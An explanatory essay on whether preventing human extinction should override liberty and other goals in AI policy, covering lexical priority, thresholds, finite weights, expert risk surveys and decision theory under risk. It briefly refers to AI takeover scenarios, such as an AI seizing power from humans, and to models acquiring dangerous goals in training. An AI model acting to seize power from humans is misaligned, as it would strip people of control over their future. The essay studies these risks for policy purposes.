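# Should preventing human extinction override every other goal in AI strategy?

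## What the question asks and which AI decisions it affects

Many researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence think it could one day cause human extinction. Philosophers, AI researchers and governments disagree about how to weigh this danger against other aims, such as personal liberty, democratic government and the benefits of new technology. Some put survival first, because nothing else of value is possible once everyone is dead. Others reply that such a rule could justify permanent dictatorship or total surveillance.

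Governments could agree on a worldwide halt to the development of more advanced AI. Enforcing the halt would require intrusive monitoring, such as inspectors in every large data centre, a register of who owns advanced chips, and perhaps the power to read the messages of researchers suspected of secret work. Suppose, for illustration, that the halt would lower the chance of human extinction this century from 5% to 4%. Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about whether to impose the halt, because they disagree about how much liberty people should give up to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

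### Extinction, existential catastrophe and lexical priority

Extinction means the death of all human beings. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future, such as a global totalitarian regime that never ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the idea. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he divided existential risks into four classes: humanity might die out early, survive without ever reaching its full technological capacity, reach that capacity in a bad form that can't be fixed, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

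Using the wider term, existential catastrophe, changes how a government would assess the halt. One of Bostrom's examples of permanent stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and a halt that nobody could ever lift might come close to that. A government trying only to prevent extinction could ignore this possibility, but one trying to prevent existential catastrophe would have to count the halt itself among the dangers.

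Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AI systems killed every human being and built a civilisation of their own, that would be extinction in the ordinary sense but arguably not in his. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that an AI might take all power from humans and create a future of almost no value, yet still conserve the species much as humans conserve giant pandas. Humans would not be extinct, but this would be an existential catastrophe.

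One aim has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second can make up for any loss of the first, however small. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that start with the same letter.

### Four strengths of priority

A government that gave survival strict lexical priority would impose the halt even if it cut the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point and the monitoring were ten times harsher, since liberty, health and wealth could only break ties between equally safe options. Almost nobody explicitly defends this position, and it runs into formal problems once every available action carries some risk. The best-known statement resembling it is from an earlier essay by Bostrom, who wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". But MacAskill and Assadi note that Bostrom was addressing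 utilitarians who want to maximise the expected sum of wellbeing and are neutral about risk.

Threshold priority is less demanding, because survival overrides other aims only while the danger exceeds a stated level. If the level is 1% per century, a government would impose the halt at 5%, keep it in place at 4%, and go back to weighing costs as usual once the risk fell below 1%. People often reason this way about aircraft and nuclear reactors, though they seldom turn it into a general doctrine about AI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI experts, and MIT Sloan summarises one result as catastrophic risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats even a 5% chance of killing everyone as cause for extreme alarm. Both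 are judgements that the risk is intolerable, but threshold priority also requires every other aim to give way until the risk is tolerable, which neither judgement establishes by itself.

Survival could instead have a very large finite weight, so that a big enough loss elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose the harm of the monitoring counts as 1 and the harm of extinction as *W*. The halt is justified if *W* times the cut in extinction risk is more than 1. If *W* is 1,000, a cut of one percentage point gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the benefit of the halt is ten times the harm. A cut of a hundredth of a percentage point gives only 0.1, so the government should refuse.

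Bostrom gives reducing existential risk a large but finite weight, *W*. He wants existential risk to be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and his rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He also writes that the rule is not absolutely valid, because there are clearly other moral ends. In practice, his view may differ little from a lexical rule, which would always put reducing the risk first. His estimates of how many people could live in the future make *W* so large that almost any real cut in risk would justify almost any ordinary sacrifice.

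MacAskill and Assadi treat survival as one serious aim among several. They imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Extinction would destroy all of that future's value, and the world government would destroy a twentieth of it, so *W* is 20, and 20 × 0.01 is 0.2, well below 1. They conclude that the world government is the worse option, although maxipok recommends it. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the result changes because the harm is permanent, so a longer or larger future increases the loss from bad government as well as the loss from extinction. This argument has little force against an AI halt if the monitoring used to enforce it would end after twenty years.

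Some writers take a position between these last two. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should be a main concern in today's decisions. More of them now work on extreme concentrations of power, and fewer on events that would kill everyone. Hutchinson is inclined to agree with them in part, but doubts that the two dangers are of similar importance, mainly because the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade over time, while those of extinction do not.

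### The decisions that depend on the answer

The most immediate decision is whether to pause AI development, and for how long. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) until 2040. By the autumn, leaders of the AI companies were also asking for a slowdown. President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The four strengths of priority imply quite different lengths for a pause. Under the strict rule, it continues as long as another year of delay would reduce the risk at all, which could be forever. With a threshold, it ends when the risk falls below that threshold, and with a finite weight, it ends when another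 year would do more harm than good. Someone who sees survival as one aim among several will also want to know who controls the pause, and whether they can be made to give up that control.

Polling suggests that the American public has several aims for AI at once. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. The pollsters did not report which aim people would choose if the two conflicted.

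A second group of decisions concerns who may train large models and how closely to monitor them. A licensing rule could keep careless developers out, but it would also protect established companies from new rivals and give officials a say over who does research. Computing power is the natural thing to monitor, because the largest models need many specialised chips and data centres are hard to hide. It is less clear how far the monitoring should reach. A government could inspect only the few biggest sites and accept some risk from smaller ones. Under the strict rule, it would have to keep extending inspections, to private computers if necessary, as long as each extension reduced the risk of extinction.

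Another decision is whether one project or many should build superintelligence. A single project with no rival to beat could take the time to be careful, but it would also hold more power than any institution in history. If survival takes strict priority, a single project is the better choice even if it is only slightly safer. MacAskill and Assadi instead suggest working for distributed power, with no single country or company predominant. The spread of AI capability may limit this choice. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 46% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If the majority is right, keeping to one project would take a lot of coercion.

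### How likely is extinction from AI?

The most cited figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The 1,321 people who received the most general question on the subject estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

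Some critics think the survey overstates the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to one version of this criticism, that worried people were more eager to reply. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the number, but it does not make the number a reliable forecast, and Grace does not claim that it does.

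In a newer survey, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about a less extreme event: AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. Unless humanity died out very gradually, extinction would be one case of such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster must give it at most the same probability.

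Individual forecasts vary far more. They reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The table draws on two Axios pieces, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and a review, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

| Forecaster | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
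|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Extinction | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | "Doom", variously defined | 20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", variously defined | 99.99% | Axios |
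| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | "Doom", variously defined | Under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

The estimates vary partly because forecasters are often estimating different events, as the middle column shows, and the choice of event can change the figure severalfold. In a reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance that the human species survives past 2100, given that AI takes control from it, at more than 50% and perhaps 80% or higher. A person who accepted the 80% and thought a takeover 20% likely would put the chance of extinction by that route at only about 4%. MacAskill puts the chance of an event this century that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1%. That figure is the relevant one for extinction in Bostrom's broad sense, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who cares whether humans are part of that future.

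Forecasters also make different assumptions about what people will do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* separates those who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from those who think it could but won't. Both groups may estimate a 50% chance of catastrophe, but only the second group's view gives a reason to expect that halting AI development would help much.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range when organisers put a close variant of the 2023 question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, but those people had chosen to attend an event on the subject. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many technical experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Surveys can also ask an open-ended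 question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not the main concern. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher may think extinction possible and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

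No one has a method for settling these differences. Hinton, whose own figure appears in the table, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and found that they converged on about 10%, but their agreement doesn't help because they had probably learned the published human estimates in training.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much priority preventing extinction gets. A strict lexical rule requires knowing only whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. A threshold rule depends on the level of risk, and most of the figures above would exceed a 1% threshold, though LeCun's would not. A finite weight requires knowing how much a policy would reduce the risk, which hardly anyone has estimated. The closest estimate is the gap between 2% and 10% in the Forecasting Research Institute's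 survey. But the survey compares slow AI progress with fast progress, and AI happening to advance slowly is different from governments forcing it to stop.

### What the 2023 extinction statement claims

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that is still usually cited as evidence of expert concern. According to the statement, the world should treat the prevention of extinction by AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and its two examples of such risks are nuclear war and pandemics. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says it aims to "open up discussion".

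The signatories agreed that the risk is real and deserves attention from governments worldwide. The sentence they signed gives no probability or date, and it does not mention a pause, a licence or any limit on liberty. Calling the risk "a global priority alongside" other risks does not give it lexical priority. Governments spend heavily on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but they still weigh those efforts against cost, trade and civil rights. Someone who believes in strict lexical priority could sign the statement as a minimum, but so could someone who would reject the worldwide halt. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, asked in the press release for the same level of effort that the world had given nuclear risks. In the same release, the Center also called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

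## Whether a lexical rule can guide decisions under risk

Lexical priority gives a clear answer when a government knows what each choice will lead to. If one policy would certainly kill everybody and another would certainly reduce liberty, a government that puts survival first chooses the second. In decisions about AI, the outcomes are uncertain. Launching a powerful new model has some chance, perhaps a minute one, of leading to human extinction. So does refusing to launch it, because the model might have helped to stop a pandemic. To apply the rule, a government has to know how to treat an action that only might cause extinction.

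Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised a puzzle about absolute moral prohibitions. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and someone could save them by killing the skier. If it is always wrong to kill a person who endangers others by accident, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier is doing it on purpose? In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) argues that every theory containing lexical priority, a term from John Rawls, faces the same difficulty, and that all the natural answers to it fail.

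### Forbidding actions that might cause extinction

Suppose a company asks a government for permission to launch a model that would speed up medical research and save many lives. On the strictest reading of the rule, the government must refuse if the launch has any chance of leading to extinction. But almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, so the government would also have to forbid new airports and chemistry degrees. Huemer describes someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong. Whatever she does, she might be breaking a promise she has forgotten, so everything she does is wrong. The government is in the same position, because refusing the launch also carries some risk of extinction.

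A duty to take every chance of preventing extinction would also use up the whole budget. Huemer makes this point about a view he attributes to Derek Parfit, that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. If any chance of a masterpiece outweighs any improvement in the lives of the poor, all charitable money should go to training artists, because almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough help. A government that treated extinction the same way would keep hiring AI safety researchers until the money ran out, as long as each new one had some chance of helping to prevent it.

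At the other extreme, a government could forbid only actions that are certain to cause extinction. This rule would have no practical use because it would never forbid anything. Even a government that accepted Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.99% chance of extinction could approve the launch if the benefits were large enough.

That leaves a limit somewhere in between. Suppose no launch may carry more than a 1% chance of extinction, and the government may weigh smaller risks against the benefits. Two companies apply to launch models. Each model has an independent 0.6% chance of causing extinction and would bring enormous benefits, so the government may approve either one, whether or not it approves the other. But the chance that both are safe is 0.994 × 0.994, or about 98.8%. Approving both therefore carries a risk of about 1.2%, which the limit rules out however great the benefits are.

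Huemer thinks this breaks an obvious principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and acceptable to do B whether or not one does A, it should be acceptable to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases in which the actions interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires alone might make a bomb safe, while cutting both would set it off. The two AI models don't interact in this way.

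A limit causes the same trouble when it creates duties. Suppose a government must fund any project with more than a 1% chance of preventing extinction, whatever the cost, and it is considering two research projects with a 0.6% chance each. If it considers them separately, it may turn both down and build hospitals instead, but if an official puts them on the agenda as a single package, the government must fund them both.

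The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the total risk from a series of decisions. The first launch would then use up most of the limit, and the government would refuse the other. Huemer tests this fix on criminal courts. Suppose courts may not exceed a certain risk of punishing an innocent person, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials they will still almost certainly punish somebody innocent, so a limit on the total risk would rule out nearly any system of criminal justice. In the AI case, a 1% limit would allow about a thousand launches that each had a 0.001% chance of causing extinction. The government would then have to refuse the next one, even if it would cure cancer.

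It is also unclear whose launches should count. If the government counts launches in other countries, a reckless launch abroad could block a nearly harmless one at home. If each company has its own allowance, a company can double its allowance by splitting in two.

Another repair limits the risk to each individual instead of the risk that anyone at all will be harmed. This might help the courts, because any one person has only a small chance of a wrongful conviction. It doesn't help with extinction, which threatens everyone at once. Approving both models exposes every person alive to the full 1.2% risk. Forbidding only intended harm, as some versions of the doctrine of double effect do, doesn't help either. No AI company intends to kill everybody, so the prohibition would not cover accidents.

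Threshold priority, as described in the previous section, limits the total danger over a century rather than the danger from each launch, so it avoids the puzzle about the two companies. But while the total danger is above the limit, the government has to do whatever reduces it most, which means ranking its options by the probability of survival alone.

### Maximising the chance of survival

A government could adopt this ranking as its whole rule and use every other aim only to break ties. The rule gives an answer in every case and never contradicts itself. H. Orri Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, notes that the rule implies Bostrom's maxipok if the catastrophe is human extinction.

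Under a lexical rule, any gain in the chance of survival, however small, overrides every other goal. Suppose a free society has a 4% chance of extinction this century, and permanent surveillance of every home would lower it to 3.9999999%. With about eight billion people alive, that one-in-a-billion reduction is equivalent to saving about eight lives, and the rule would require the government to impose the surveillance. Counting future generations would make the gain look much larger, which raises a separate dispute about tiny probabilities of vast value. However that dispute is resolved, the rule would require the surveillance even if only the people alive today counted.

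Under a lexical rule that puts survival first, liberty would affect the choice between two policies only if both had exactly the same effect on the chance of survival. That will almost never be true of policies that differ in any important way, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

### Infinite disvalue and the continuity axiom

Economists and philosophers usually analyse risky choices with expected utility theory. The theory assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and values an option at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates this with two charities. One is certain to save one person, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The riskier charity saves ten people in expectation, so the theory ranks it higher.

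The straightforward way to give survival lexical priority in expected utility theory is to make extinction infinitely bad, since large enough benefits would outweigh any finite harm. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor who can save a dying patient with any of three medicines, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of causing a fatal reaction. If death is infinitely bad, all three have the same expected utility, minus infinity, and the doctor may choose any of them.

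Suppose those are the chances of extinction from a reckless, an ordinary and a very careful launch of the same AI model. A government that regarded extinction as infinitely bad would have no reason to prefer the careful launch, which is an odd result for a theory meant to put safety first. Chad Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this the permissiveness problem.

Infinite utilities conflict with the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind standard expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if outcome O₁ is better than O₂ and O₂ is better than O₃, then there is some probability *p* at which O₂ is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of O₁ and a chance 1 − *p* of O₃.

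Let O₁ be a world in which AI cures most diseases, O₂ the world without that AI, and O₃ extinction, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1,000. The gamble is exactly as good as O₂ when

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1,000) = 0,

which gives *p* = 1,000/1,001. The launch is then worth the risk if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Making extinction a million times worse would push the acceptable chance far lower, but never to zero. Someone who gives survival lexical priority denies that there is any acceptable chance at all, and so rejects the axiom.

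Defenders of the continuity axiom, which a lexical rule violates, point out that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Smith replies that this argument is circular, because crossing a road and accepting a lottery in which death is a possible outcome are the same kind of gamble only if one already accepts expected utility theory. A person who drops continuity but keeps the other standard axioms can still rank all gambles consistently. A lexical rule is therefore coherent, so objections to it have to be based on what it would require people to do.

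### Utilities with several dimensions

Lee-Stronach defends lexical priority by giving each outcome several utilities instead of one. In his example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving vehicles. She believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death, so she scores each outcome first for safety and then for satisfaction. If she raises the limit, there is a 5% chance that careless pedestrians will bring the safety score to −1,000, for an expected score of −50. If she keeps the limit, there is a 5% chance of a safety score of −2, for an expected score of −0.1. She therefore keeps the limit, and would consider satisfaction only if the expected safety scores were equal.

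This solves the permissiveness problem. If extinction scores −1 on survival, the three launches have expected scores of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, and the careful launch scores highest. By itself, though, this method is the same as the ranking rule two sections back, so it has the same difficulty with one-in-a-billion gains.

Lee-Stronach therefore adds a de minimis threshold, below which a decision-maker ignores a possibility. In another version of the example, a higher speed limit would make pedestrians more alert, so the chance of carelessness would be only 0.1%. Under the current limit, carelessness is much more likely but does less harm, and the expected safety score is −0.9 for keeping the limit and −1 for raising it. Without a threshold, the official must keep the limit. If she ignores any possibility whose odds against the most likely alternative are below 1 to 99, she ignores the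 0.1% chance and may raise the limit.

She ignores the possibility with by far the greatest loss. With the same threshold, a government could ignore a 0.9% chance of extinction. Lee-Stronach would not recommend that, because he lets the threshold vary with the stakes. Officials should use whichever threshold would have the best expected results if they followed it as a rule. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory, for example, would make slow and inaccurate decisions about public safety.

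But "best" here means best for safety, with passenger satisfaction only breaking ties between thresholds. Under the same rule for AI, a government may ignore a small chance of extinction only if doing so makes extinction less likely overall, perhaps because its analysts can then study larger dangers. It may not ignore the chance on the grounds that the precautions would restrict liberty too much. The threshold therefore gives hardly any protection to the people whose homes the government wants to monitor.

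The two 0.6% launches need a different answer. Lee-Stronach argues that such puzzles disappear once the decision-maker lists all the possibilities and settles what she cares about. If a danger falls on the whole population equally, as in a nuclear disaster, she may care only about the overall chance that it happens. Extinction is such a danger, so the government should consider the launches together and count the full 1.2%. This works well if the government receives both applications at the same time. If they arrive five years apart, it has to predict later applications before it can judge the earlier one. Stefánsson raises this problem for precautionary rules in general, because a risk manager would need to foresee every future decision and remember every past one.

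### Risk as abnormality

Smith accepts much of this approach but finds a flaw in any threshold that uses probability. Suppose that someone picks a pill at random from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned, and may ignore any risk below one in five million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is only one in ten million, so someone who considers the ten pills separately may ignore each of them, and therefore the whole danger.

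An AI company could, without any dishonesty, divide a risk into parts small enough for a government to ignore. Suppose its model has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the government ignores risks below 0.01%, and the company's safety report divides the danger by method and date into 1,000 scenarios of 0.001% each. Every scenario is below the threshold, so the government would ignore the entire 1% risk. Lee-Stronach's use of odds stops a decision-maker from ignoring every possible outcome, but Smith shows that the results can still depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

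His solution is to measure risk for this purpose by abnormality, meaning how much explanation an outcome would need if it happened. If a sober driver with a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip to the pharmacy, something must explain it, such as failed brakes or a sudden loss of consciousness. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from the pile needs no special explanation. Unlike probabilities, degrees of abnormality do not add up. The outcome "A or B" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so dividing a danger into small pieces never makes it negligible.

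This makes testing especially important for AI. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* discusses radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off. A high level in one batch is not abnormal just because most materials release very little, but it would need explaining if inspectors had thoroughly tested the batch and cleared it. By the same reasoning, a government could not dismiss the danger from an untested AI model just because earlier models were harmless, but it might do so after thorough tests. This seems right, though people who disagree about the danger will then disagree about whether the tests were thorough enough.

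Abnormality doesn't add up, which solves the puzzle of the pills but creates a harder problem. Under Smith's theory, a long series of tested launches is no more worrying than the least abnormal failure among them. Suppose each launch has an independent 0.001% chance of causing extinction, and each failure would be abnormal enough to ignore. Over 100,000 launches, the chance that at least one causes extinction is about 63%, yet the theory still allows the government to ignore that risk. Smith admits that his theory can classify a probable outcome as negligible and calls this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and stresses that people may ignore such outcomes but don't have to.

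In other cases the theory is extremely strict. If one pill in a billion is poisoned, it is still too dangerous to give a friend with a headache a pill from the batch, because picking the poisoned one would need no special explanation. If the goals that an AI model acquires in training are partly a matter of luck, as far as anyone can tell, then dangerous goals are like the poisoned pill, and a lexical rule forbids the launch however unlikely they are. But if dangerous goals would have to come from an identifiable fault, the theory allows the government to ignore them. The decision would depend much more on whether dangerous goals would come from luck or from a fault than on how likely the disaster is.

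Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson object that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks. Smith thinks a driver may reasonably choose a shop by its prices, even though the driver might hit a diplomat's car on the way and indirectly set off a nuclear war. That is a good reply for shoppers, but a ministry that licenses advanced AI has far more reason to consider extinction. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) reject de minimis thresholds altogether. They argue that any such threshold either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, including the certain death of a person, or is unusable for people with limited information and limited ability to calculate.

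### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a more familiar rule for dangers that science can't yet measure, the precautionary principle. Its best-known version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration and is quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Under it, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures". This is much weaker than lexical priority because the measures must be cost-effective.

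In 2021 Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches proposed a stronger version, which Stefánsson sets out formally. It uses two utility functions. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second, *u*₂, covers all ordinary costs and benefits. A decision-maker picks the option with the higher expected *u*₁, and compares expected *u*₂ only if the options tie on expected *u*₁.

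When the catastrophe is extinction, this rule again means maximising the chance of survival, but Bartha and DesRoches give a practical argument for it. In many urgent decisions, nobody knows the probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate expected utility. Suppose a government can't tell whether a launch carries a 0.1% or a 10% chance of extinction, but is confident that refusing adds no risk. The lexical rule gives it a simple reason to refuse. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Bartha and Daniel Steel, later extended the model to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. A government with a fixed budget for AI safety and pandemic defence would divide it to minimise the chance of extinction from either source.

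Stefánsson accepts that the lexical rule may do better in practice than attempts at exact calculation, but he finds it very hard to believe as a theory of what matters. In 2008 some critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed their claims, and Stefánsson thinks the experiment was justified. But nobody could be 100% certain that Rössler was wrong, so the lexical rule would have required CERN to abandon the collider, whatever its scientific value. Ignoring risks below a de minimis threshold would have allowed the experiment, but one more dissenting professor could have raised the estimated risk above that threshold.

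Making the threshold vague leads to a different problem. Suppose a government treats differences in extinction risk of less than 0.1 percentage points as too small to matter. An AI company offers a series of upgrades, each of which makes the country richer and adds 0.05 points of risk. The government prefers each upgrade to the model before it. But twenty upgrades add one percentage point of risk, so the government prefers the original model to the latest one, which makes its preferences circular. It could avoid this by treating neither choice as acceptable in borderline cases, but then it would have no permissible option. Stefánsson concludes that any lexical version of the principle must accept extreme sensitivity to trivial differences, circular preferences or paralysis.

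He concedes that extinction is the best case for a sharp line, since a species either dies out or survives. There is no such line for deaths in an epidemic, where one more death can't turn a tolerable outcome into an intolerable one. Existential catastrophe in the wider sense also lacks one, because a permanent loss of humanity's potential can be larger or smaller. Anyone who drew a line there would have to explain why a loss of 80% takes absolute priority over everything else if a loss of 79% does not.

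Widening the top category also brings liberty into it. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) extend the lexical model to cover ethical catastrophes, prompted by the use of the precautionary principle to bar men who have sex with men from giving blood. If permanent loss of freedom belongs in the same category as extinction, lexical priority no longer settles a conflict between them, and the government has to weigh one against the other, which the rule was meant to avoid.

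### When a pause and a launch both carry risk

The practical case for a lexical rule is strongest when one option is dangerous and the other is safe. But a pause in AI development may not be safe, since it could leave the world without tools that would have prevented a pandemic, or let a secret, less careful project take the lead. Stefánsson notes that when every option could end in extinction, the lexical rule requires choosing the one least likely to do so, however small the difference.

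Suppose analysts estimate that a launch carries a 3% risk of extinction, with 2% from AI and 1% from everything else. They estimate that a pause carries a 2.9% risk, with 0.5% from secret AI projects and 2.4% from everything else. Under a lexical rule, the government must pause and impose whatever surveillance that takes. If another team then raises the 2.4% to 2.6%, the risk from a pause becomes 3.1%, and the government must launch, whatever that does to jobs or the distribution of power. A revision of 0.2 percentage points reverses the policy, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than that.

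Bartha and DesRoches's practical argument is much weaker here. A government can compare a risky option with a safe one without exact figures, but comparing a 2.9% risk with a 3% risk requires better figures than anyone has. Some philosophers would turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes Stephen Gardiner's proposal to use maximin only under certain conditions, including a plausible threat of significant harm and a lack of reliable probabilities. AI arguably meets both of these conditions. But extinction is the worst outcome of both a launch and a pause, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

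A defender of lexical priority could treat options as tied whenever the ranges of reasonable estimates of their extinction risk overlap, and then choose between them on the basis of liberty and the other aims. For AI, however, these ranges are so wide that they would overlap in almost every case. Survival would officially keep its priority but would seldom affect a decision, much as if the rule applied only when extinction was certain.

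A finite weight makes the choice less sensitive to the estimates. With the previous section's weights of 1 for the monitoring and 1,000 for extinction, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk that the analysts originally estimated would exactly offset the harm of the monitoring, so the government would find the choice close. The revised estimate would count against the pause only in proportion to its size, and a less intrusive pause would still rank above a more intrusive one with almost the same effect on the risk.

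## How much preventing extinction is worth

A government that gives survival a finite weight has to decide how large that weight should be. The 1,000 in the earlier examples was only an illustration. Economists who count only people alive today arrive at much smaller weights than philosophers who count everyone who might ever live, but even the economists' weights would justify spending far more on safety than governments do now.

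### Three reasons to put survival first

Survival is a precondition of everything else people value. People have to be alive to enjoy liberty, justice or friendship, so a government that let everyone die to protect liberty would lose the liberty too. When a policy is certain to cause extinction, this argument supports giving survival lexical priority over other goals, because no other good would remain to trade survival for.

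Survival is a precondition of everything else we value, but that doesn't give it lexical priority when extinction is only a risk. Suppose a free society has a 96% chance of surviving the century and would be worth 100 if it did, while a closely monitored society has a 97% chance and would be worth 95. Neither is worth anything if everyone dies. The free society is the better choice because its expected value is 0.96 × 100 = 96, compared with 0.97 × 95, or about 92, for the monitored one. Similarly, being alive is a precondition of everything in a person's own life, yet people accept a small risk of death when they drive to see their friends. A defender of lexical priority also has to claim that survival has a value of its own that no amount of anything else can match.

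Extinction is also irreversible. Societies have recovered from famines, wars and dictatorships, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the billion years or so that Earth may stay habitable, particularly if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. He adds that a new species might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. Since later generations can correct some mistakes, a permanent loss should count for much more than a temporary one. But the extra weight is still finite, and it applies equally to a permanent dictatorship.

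The last argument is that the future could be vast. If humanity survives for even a small part of the time available, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. This argument gives preventing extinction by far the largest weight, but that weight is also finite unless the future has infinite value. Infinite value would bring back the difficulty from the previous section, in which a reckless launch and a careful one count as equally bad.

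### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for the importance of the future in 1984, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He asked which is greater, the difference between the first and second outcomes or the difference between the second and third. He believed that the difference between the second and third was "very much greater", though he thought most people would choose the other.

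Most people think the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. If only deaths matter, they are right. With about eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit thought extinction made the greater difference because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, so it would interrupt civilisation's history rather than end it. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and if its whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

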